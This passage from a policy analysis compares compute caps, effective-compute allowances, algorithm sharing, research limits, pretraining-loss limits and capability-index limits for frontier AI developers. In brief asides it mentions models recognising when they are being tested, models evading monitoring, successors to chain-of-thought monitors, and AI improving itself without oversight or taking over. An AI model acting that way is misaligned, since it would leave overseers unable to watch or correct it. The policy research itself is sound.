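Suppose developer A starts with an efficiency of 2 and developer B with 1, measured against B's original method. The cap is 40 operations, and both developers would double their efficiency within a year unless stopped. The table shows how much training each could do at the end of that year.

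| Rule | A's operations | A's effective compute | B's operations | B's effective compute | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at 40 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Lower cap for everyone | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Separate allowances | 10 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Shared algorithms and a lower cap | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| No new algorithms | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

Separate allowances leave *k* at 2 but stop it from affecting how far each developer can go. Only sharing changes *k* itself.

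### Lowering the cap for everyone

The simplest adjustment is to cut the cap each year at the rate algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A typical developer's largest permitted run then keeps the same effective compute, and the regulator needs to estimate only one rate of improvement for the whole industry.

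Lowering the cap cuts both developers' operations by the same proportion, so *k* doesn't change unless A's advantage depends on scale. In the lottery contest, A's odds stay the same while the cap binds both. In the all-pay auction, B does slightly worse. If both double their efficiency and the cap falls from 40 to 20, B's chance of winning drops from 4% to 1%, because A now needs only 10 operations to pass B's limit. The best model averages about 36 units of effective compute, close to the original 32.5 and far below the 65 it would average if the cap stayed at 40.

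The regulator also has to decide whose efficiency gains should change the cap. Suppose A doubles its efficiency from 2 to 4 while B's stays the same, and the regulator halves the cap from 40 to 20. A can still reach 80 units of effective compute, but B's maximum falls from 40 to 20 because of a discovery it cannot use. A's expected profit in the all-pay auction rises to 95, compared with 90 if the cap had stayed at 40.

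An error in the assumed rate of progress compounds. If the regulator assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year and it actually grows sixfold, the cap permits eight times the intended effective compute after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that, by one estimate, the Transformer alone was worth around two years of average progress, and that a similar discovery might come with little warning.

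A regulator could avoid forecasting by responding to measured capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums according to an index of many benchmarks, ideally including private ones that are harder to game. The government could adjust a FLOP cap using the same index, which would also reflect gains from reinforcement learning. However, the index would change only after someone had trained a more capable model.

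Enforcement also gets harder each year because inspectors must find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, that limit would have to fall below two chips after two years and below one after three to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

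### Separate allowances

Under the second approach, each developer's limit is *M* divided by its own efficiency. An auditor must measure that efficiency against the reference method's loss curve before the run, and inspectors still count operations during it. The auditor would watch each developer train models at several scales with its current methods, on data the auditor supplies, and measure the models' losses on text that no developer has trained on. The auditor would then extrapolate the results to larger runs to find the number of operations at which the developer's effective compute would equal *M*.

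The tests need not use much compute. Together, runs using a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the final run's compute would add about 14% to the developer's total.

Using the same training data for every developer makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out any advantage from better data. If A gets a factor of 1.5 from its algorithms and another factor of 2 from private data, the test will measure only the 1.5, and A will be able to reach twice the intended limit. The auditor could let developers use their own data, but a developer could then use its worst data to appear less efficient.

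Every developer gains by looking less efficient than it is. In the all-pay auction with a cap of 40, even a slight underestimate of A's efficiency lets A exceed B's limit and raises A's expected profit from 30 to 80. A could leave its best technique out of the tests or deliberately tune its models badly. Deliberate bad tuning is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, and the dropout setting described earlier made roughly an eightfold difference on its own.

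The auditor could require the developer to use the same code in the tests and in the final run, then compare the finished model's loss with the forecast. A large gap between them would justify a penalty, though the developer would already have the model by then.

Developers could also exploit the timing of audits. If an auditor measures efficiency once a year and A's efficiency then triples, A can reach three times the intended limit by the end of the year. Developers would have a reason to hold back discoveries until just after an audit. With quarterly audits, the same rate of progress would let A exceed the limit by about 30%.

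Small test runs can mislead even when everyone is honest. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. An auditor who tested only at the smaller scale would set the allowance for a run of 10²⁵ about 3.6 times too high. If the advantage grew by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, tests at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ would give factors of about 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1, and the auditor could extrapolate correctly to 4. But all three tests would miss a technique that begins to help only above 10²⁴. Some techniques make small runs worse, so a developer could have a good reason to leave them out of the tests.

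A more basic objection is that separate allowances penalise good research. Developer A funds the research that finds a better algorithm and is then allowed fewer operations, while developer B keeps a larger allowance because its methods are worse.

The usual reply is correct that the rule limits A's effective compute but still lets A keep the money it saves through efficiency. If *M* is 10²⁶ and *k* is 2, then at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price B would pay about $70 million to reach the limit and A would pay about $35 million. If A doubled its efficiency again, it would save another $17.5 million. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, whose infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in a single quarter. Better algorithms may be worth more for the money they save on experiments and on serving customers, which this cap doesn't restrict.

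A regulator could compromise by dividing *M* by the square root of efficiency. With *M* = 40, A would get about 28 operations and could reach 57 units of effective compute. In a lottery contest with *r* = 1 and limits strict enough to bind both developers, A would win 59% of the time, compared with 67% under a FLOP cap and 50% under full adjustment. The compromise would have no effect in the all-pay auction, where A could still exceed B's limit and win 96% of the time.

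### Company triggers for safety tests

AI companies have some experience measuring effective compute, though they used it to decide when to test their models rather than when to stop training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for tests after a fourfold increase since the last fully tested model.

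Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from *K* times as much training compute. It planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, chosen for their relevance to dangerous capabilities. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure. It had no way to express improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, in the same units, so it measured those by time and required a check once six months' worth had accumulated.

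The same policy contained something close to an effective-compute cap. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with the same or greater effective compute. It would monitor new models during pretraining and pause training on any that reached the first model's effective compute until the protection was in place.

Anthropic had trouble making such predictions even with full access to its own models. Its first policy required tests to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of that policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it did not design its tests in one area to establish this margin, because its techniques did not allow confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

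Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 around published goals and risk reports. The version that took effect that July still uses effective compute, at least to describe the speed of progress. In one example, threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scaleup over the same period. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

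If the ninefold figure were a yearly rate, OpenAI's original trigger would require tests about every four months, Anthropic's every seven or eight, and Google DeepMind's every ten.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the *Preparedness Framework* as independent of specific compute thresholds in law. That would still allow the company to test at each doubling of effective compute.

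A testing trigger can tolerate errors in measuring effective compute that would make a cap unworkable. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 20% error moves a test by about a month, but the same error in an allowance could decide which developer wins. Anthropic also measured growth against its own baseline, so its figures could not have shown whether it was more efficient than OpenAI.

### Sharing algorithms

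If every developer has the same efficiency, *k* is 1 and the two kinds of cap are equivalent. A regulator could then limit raw operations without measuring each developer's efficiency, though it would still have to lower the limit as the shared algorithms improved.

*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors, describes a well-known plan for such sharing. In "Plan A", the policy they recommend, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

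In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that this transparency roughly means everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and can run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. Its main purpose is to let governments examine each other's research and agree to ban whatever worries them, but it also makes competition more equal. Plan A also tries to slow the search for new algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs.

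Publication would probably not bring *k* all the way to 1. A company might keep an advantage in private data, or in staff who know from experience how to make a technique work.

The cap would also have to come down when sharing began. If B adopted A's methods and the FLOP cap stayed at 40, both developers could reach 80 units of effective compute. Lowering the cap to 20 would limit both to 40, with the same results as an effective-compute cap of 40.

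Licensing would let A charge for its methods, but A would rarely agree to it under a FLOP cap. With a cap of 40 in the all-pay auction, sharing would reduce A's expected profit by 70 and raise B's by only 10, so B would not pay a fee high enough for A to accept. With a cap of 10 in the lottery contest, A would lose about 17 and B would gain about 17, so they would have no joint gain to split. The regulator would have to make licensing compulsory or pay A itself.

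Under an effective-compute cap of 40, A loses nothing by sharing and B gains 20, so both would benefit if B paid A any fee below 20. They might therefore agree to share without compulsion, unless A feared new rivals.

Sharing algorithms creates a different problem if some developers are outside the agreement. According to backslashN, Plan A assumes that publishing algorithms is safe because inspectors will watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations casts doubt on that assumption. One reply to backslashN's post concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and a pause could not last as long.

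By MIRI's figures, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that inspectors could usually find, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If its owners had only algorithms a third as efficient, they would need almost a year to train an equally capable model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at monitored sites. The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips, about 10,000 H100 equivalents in a country with 670,000.

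Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more. This offers limited reassurance, given what a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do.

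Developers inside the agreement could instead share algorithms only with one another, under a duty of secrecy. This would bring *k* close to 1 within the group and keep outsiders behind for longer. But employees of many companies would then know the algorithms, which are much easier to steal than chips.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding a research ban to their FLOP cap: steady algorithmic progress would undermine the cap, a sudden breakthrough might do the same, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute. They would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars from the ban.

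They think inspectors could enforce the research ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. For permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, such as those on a list. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

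The ban alone would leave *k* near its starting value, but the list of approved methods might change it more. If the list included A's best methods and anyone could use them, B would catch up. If it included only published methods, A would have to stop using its secret ones, and *k* would fall without any outsider learning them. A would keep its lead only if the inspectors approved a separate list for each developer.

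A list of approved methods would also make separate allowances easier to administer. The auditor could measure each method's efficiency once instead of testing every developer repeatedly. Developers would then have fewer chances to understate their efficiency, though differences in data would remain.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose restricting research less directly, by limiting the compute companies use for it. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. The limit would apply to all work that makes models more capable, including experimenting on algorithms, preparing data, training new models and running existing models to help with any of these. In their example, the limit cuts this work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

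This limit would stop a company from moving its spare chips into experiments, which a cap on individual training runs would not do. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to adopt a more lasting policy.

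The limit would slow changes in *k* more than it would reduce *k* itself. Suppose A's efficiency grows fourfold a year and B's threefold, so *k* rises by a third each year. If the limit made both take two years to achieve a year's progress, *k* would rise by about 15% a year instead, so A would stay ahead and its lead would grow more slowly.

A percentage limit also lets wealthier developers use more compute. If developer A has a million chips and developer B has 250,000, a 15% limit allows A to use 150,000 chips for research and training and B to use 37,500. A common limit in chip-hours would remove that difference, but A would still get more from each chip-hour if its algorithms were better.

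The result depends heavily on how auditors classify projects, since work to make models safer may also make them more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work towards the limit and have companies describe a random sample of the projects they had excluded. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the limit, might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than allowed.

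Lifland and colleagues consider restricting which AI models companies can use for research, as well as restricting compute. A company might have to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from better models to better algorithms, but each company would still use its own older models, so the leader's would probably remain the best. Limiting every company to research models below the same capability level would do more to keep *k* from growing, because A could not use its better model to widen its lead.

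## Limits on pretraining loss

A common limit on pretraining loss would have much the same effect as separate allowances, but nobody would have to measure each developer's efficiency before a run. Every developer would have to stop training when its model's loss on a shared text fell to the limit. If developer B's method reaches that loss after *M* operations, developer A, which is *k* times as efficient, reaches it after *M*/*k*. For pretraining, the limit is therefore an effective-compute cap measured in loss.

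A limit on pretraining loss avoids several problems with separate allowances. A developer gains nothing by hiding its best technique from an efficiency test, because the limit applies to the model it actually trains. Better private data lowers A's loss and so counts towards the limit, whereas an efficiency test on an auditor's data would not measure this advantage. A developer can also measure loss throughout a run and stop before exceeding the limit. However, inspectors cannot enforce the limit by monitoring chips alone, because someone has to test the model itself.

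A would still reach the limit sooner. If B needs four months to reach it and *k* is 2, A can do so in two months on the same number of chips and have the market to itself for the next two. The contest models leave out this advantage because they compare only the final models.

### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki published the proposal on 22 November 2026 along with data that AI companies rarely release. The data are log-perplexities on code from OpenAI's codebase for the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an internal model from that month. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

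The argument for using loss depends on viewing a language model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, loss would remain a useful measure even if AI models did most of the work of developing their successors.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. At 0.7, a model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki also expects the main ways of auditing models to become less reliable and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

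Developers would therefore agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible milestone is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these models and how to attack each other's safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to use.

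The proposal doesn't specify the other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues point out that it doesn't name an adjudicator. According to Davidmanheim, three supporters of the idea at OpenAI, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied to criticism by saying that it was not yet a specific proposal.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes several early reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree on common limits, and linked the idea to a White House accord in which AI companies promised to develop safety standards. Tenobrus, of the research organisation METR, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency, which a FLOP cap would miss, seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

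Larsen and colleagues list four drawbacks that Pachocki's own post names:

- Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- A loss figure does not tell anyone what a model can do or which precautions it needs.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how far apart successive limits should be. Suppose developers lower the limit from 0.70 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.3, this cuts reducible loss by 5%, which takes about 1.7 times as much effective compute at the exponent of −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the floor is 0.5, the same step cuts reducible loss by 10% and takes about 3.1 times as much. Both floors are hypothetical, and a curve fitted to OpenAI's code would have its own exponent. But the example shows why lowering the limit by equal amounts need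 not produce equal changes in anything a regulator cares about.

The floor and the lack of a link to specific abilities make it harder to decide when a limit should apply. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about either problem because they think developers should slow down now anyway.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

In a quick METR analysis of the published data, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left the internal model out of the fit. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. At the newer rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the older rate.

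OpenAI released figures for only 13 models, so a few of them determine the slope of the second line. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested one reason why OpenAI's loss curve bends while two indexes of general capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can solve harder problems without predicting text any better. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

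The bend may also be specific to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used the ordinary research and computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, released around the time of the bend, as two years of research coming together. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks METR should have included it as the default.

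If gw is right, 0.156 a year is how fast one company caught up with its own plans, and it would be a poor guide for setting the next common limit. But there is some evidence that loss also dropped recently at another company. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model from November also had a much lower pretraining loss, and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

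Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the bend was an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, the kind of text OpenAI used for the test. Ivanov checked for a similar problem in open-weight models by measuring loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three results were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the main finding. This weakens the objection about code, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

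The flat part of the curve matters to a regulator at least as much as the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and its models improved greatly in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. A loss limit slightly below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

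### Models with equal loss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, sharing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the reply, lists them:

1. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.
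2. A developer can move the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
3. A limit would push effort towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence for the first drawback is a set of models with almost the same loss but very different scores on its capability index. The table gives Anthropic's figures as oaoage reports them, alongside Epoch AI's scores and their margins of error.

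| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 142 (138–143) |

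The two indexes agree closely, but Anthropic's appears to be adapted from Epoch AI's, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The Claude models' losses are close to one another but are not comparable with those of OpenAI's models.

GPT-4.5 and o3 are the most difficult pair for Pachocki's proposal. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure Ivanov cites, that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, 12 points is almost nine months of progress, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about 16 months.

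Loss and ability can also differ for reasons other than reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the right one a probability of 60%. It is always correct, and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99% nine times in ten and 1% the rest of the time. It is wrong one time in ten, but its loss is only 0.47 because it is so confident when it is right. Differences this stark are unlikely between two well-trained models on millions of tokens, so the effect probably matters much less than reinforcement learning.

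The third drawback Kaplan raises is that if a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would have more reason to spend money and research time on reinforcement learning, which can reward behaviour they did not intend. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial and says there is still no solid science of alignment, the work of making AI models pursue the aims people intend.

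Kaplan would track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, rather than rely on loss alone. The third measure reflects Kaplan's main concern, that AI might begin to improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies and to support outside evaluators who audit developers.

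Faisal summarises Kaplan's reply as a claim that OpenAI's limit would not work, but Kaplan's own wording is milder. He says that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate the drawbacks, so a loss limit could still be one part of such a system.

### Comparing losses between companies

Davidmanheim objects that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner, even if its models were no better at predicting the text.

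The distortion could be large. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 300. If each model's total loss on the passage is 200, the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.67, so only the second is below a limit of 0.70. A gap of this size normally corresponds to a sevenfold difference in effective compute with the exponent of −0.093, or a 38-fold difference with −0.05. Either is much larger than most of the estimated differences in efficiency between leading companies.

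OpenAI's staff replied that it is easy to adjust for differences between tokenizers, and they seem to be right. Dividing total loss by the length of the passage in bytes gives the same result for both models. Magic's comparison used this method, and Ivanov also corrected for tokenizer differences. Davidmanheim accepts that the proposal's wording permits an adjustment, but thinks a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

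OpenAI's curve may have the same problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer produces fewer tokens from the same text, GPT-4o's loss per token would look too high, and part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would be an artifact of the tokenizer change.

Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder than choosing the unit. On Magic's figures, a limit on loss measured on private code would let Nvidia and DeepSeek use about the same number of operations, while a limit on loss measured on worked maths problems would stop Nvidia much earlier. Ivanov's results suggest using a broad mixture of texts, because losses on single datasets did not always agree as well as losses on the mixtures did.

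### Gaming the limit

A developer at the limit would want its model to score badly on the test text but do well at everything customers pay for. With an exponent of −0.093, it could double its effective compute and stay within the limit by inflating its measured reducible loss by only about 7%. With an exponent of −0.05, 3.5% would be enough. In a lottery contest with *r* = 1, that doubling would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 67%.

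In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity with almost no harm to the abilities the developer values. Davidmanheim agrees that it would be simple to deliberately sabotage a model's performance on a known dataset, but considers loss harder to manipulate than most other measures.

Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and examine the data. The auditors could also train the model a little more to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation, and developers could then amend the standard. Unusual but defensible training choices would be harder to judge.

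If a model scores much higher on benchmarks than expected from its loss, its developer may have manipulated the loss. But reinforcement learning can produce the same gap without any manipulation, as it did with o3. Auditors would get a clearer answer by testing each model before reinforcement learning begins, when its abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.

### Saving up better algorithms

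A loss limit restricts the models that developers train but not their research. They would still have good reason to look for better algorithms, both to save money and to prepare for when the limit is relaxed or removed. AI researchers call the resulting stock of unused progress an overhang. If efficiency triples each year and the limit lasts for two years, developers could multiply their effective compute by nine when it ends, without buying more chips.

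Someone might also steal the algorithms. Stein-Perlman expects that the agreement would probably collapse if China obtained two years' worth of unused American progress. He would rather restrict the compute available for research or delay the release of new models. Larsen and colleagues also worry about theft, and add that a company could break the agreement and quickly return to roughly the original trend.

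If gw's account of OpenAI is correct, it is a small example of this. Technical trouble kept the company from using its research in a large pretraining run for two years, and when it could, loss fell seven times as fast as before. A limit on pretraining loss could have the same result when it ended.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal as a first step. They mainly reply that a later burst of progress does harm only if it outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The limit might also last, or developers might lift it so gradually that no burst occurs. Other ways of slowing AI have similar side effects. Moving compute away from research leaves a company with spare chips that it could move back, and delaying releases leaves it with powerful unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also limited research into pretraining algorithms.

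Unused progress would also change the race between A and B. Suppose they begin with efficiencies of 2 and 1. During the limit, A triples its efficiency to 6 and B doubles its efficiency to 2, so *k* rises from 2 to 3. This doesn't affect their models' loss as long as both stop at the same level. If the limit is then lifted and the developers are equally rich, A's chance of winning an uncapped lottery contest is 75%, up from 67% before the limit began. If a new common limit replaces the old one, as Pachocki intends, A reaches it sooner and with less compute but still can't go further than B.

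### Inequality in reinforcement learning

A loss limit evens out differences in pretraining but not in what developers do afterward. In the simplest illustration, reinforcement learning multiplies a model's effective compute, and one developer gets a larger multiple than the other. The next table compares A's chances in a lottery contest with *r* = 1 under a loss limit and under a FLOP cap on all training. Both limits bind, A is twice as efficient in pretraining, and both developers devote the same number of operations to reinforcement learning.

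| Advantage in reinforcement learning | A's chance, FLOP cap | A's chance, loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 50% |
| A, by a factor of 1.5 | 75% | 60% |
| B, by a factor of 1.5 | 57% | 40% |
| B, by a factor of 2 | 50% | 33% |

When A is better at both kinds of training, the loss limit makes the race more even, but A still has an advantage. When the developers have different strengths, the limit can make the race less even. In the last row, A's lead in pretraining exactly offsets B's lead in reinforcement learning under the FLOP cap. The loss limit removes A's advantage and leaves B's, so B becomes twice as likely as A to win. Developers should therefore support a loss limit if they are stronger in reinforcement learning and oppose it if they are stronger in pretraining.

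Wealth also matters again, because the limit does not restrict spending on reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in that spending doubles the gain, a developer with five times as much to spend would get about 1.6 times the gain of an equally skilled rival and have a 62% chance of winning. A FLOP cap on all training would prevent this advantage.

Some evidence suggests that companies mastered reinforcement learning at different times. In a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger observes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. The prevailing view is that Anthropic's acceleration came from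 the help of AI coding agents, and the data are too sparse to rule that out.

Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a delay like this could matter. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year (range 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3. A developer one year behind in everything except pretraining would therefore score about 7 points lower at the same loss, which is about half a year of overall progress. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 was larger, but rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, so a gap that large probably would not last.

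The same figures suggest that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress in open-weight models. Ivanov cautions that the pattern might not hold once reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would not prevent the development Kaplan most wants to avoid.

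### A limit on a capability index

Developers could instead agree on a maximum score on an index like Epoch AI's, and each could choose how to reach it. The score reflects pretraining, reinforcement learning and how well a model uses its working time, so a developer could not regain a measured lead by moving effort among them. Developer A would still spend less to reach the limit, as it would under any effective-compute cap, but its finished model could not score higher than B's.

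The index would also have shown progress that pretraining loss did not. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss curve was still almost flat.

The scores in Epoch AI's list are too imprecise to distinguish models in a close race. GPT-5.1 scores 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93, so a limit of 150 would forbid the first and allow the second, although the margin of error for Claude's score alone runs from 146.6 to 152.6. At 16.6 points a year, that six-point range equals more than four months of progress. Loss measured on a long text has much less random error, because every token is a separate test.

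The choice of tests would also favour some developers over others. If the index had many coding problems, a developer that specialised in coding would reach the cap sooner than one whose models were equally good at medicine or law. Adding subjects reduces this problem, but a developer could still compete on whatever the index left out. Good tests are also getting harder to make for the abilities that most worry Kaplan. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

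A regulator would have to decide how long a model may work on each question. Epoch AI's scores are for particular settings, such as "high" for o3 and "xhigh" for GPT-5.2. If a developer could stay under the limit by testing a model at a low setting and then sell it at a high one, the limit would have little effect.

Developers could game an index by making their models underperform on its tests, but they also want to impress customers, who see benchmark scores and try the products. A company that reported a mediocre score to the regulator and advertised an excellent model would be easy to catch. Customers never see pretraining loss, so no similar check exists for a loss limit.

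The largest practical disadvantage of an index is that developers learn the final score only after training. An agreement might therefore use loss as an early warning and allow a developer to release a model only if its index score is within the limit.

Making both limits binding would be stricter. A loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145 would together have stopped GPT-4.5 and o3, while either alone would have allowed one of them. But the combination would be harder on a developer that was good at pretraining and poor at reinforcement learning. Under the index limit alone, it could make up for weak reinforcement learning with a larger or better pretraining run. The loss limit would remove that option and could leave the developer permanently behind a rival with the opposite strengths.
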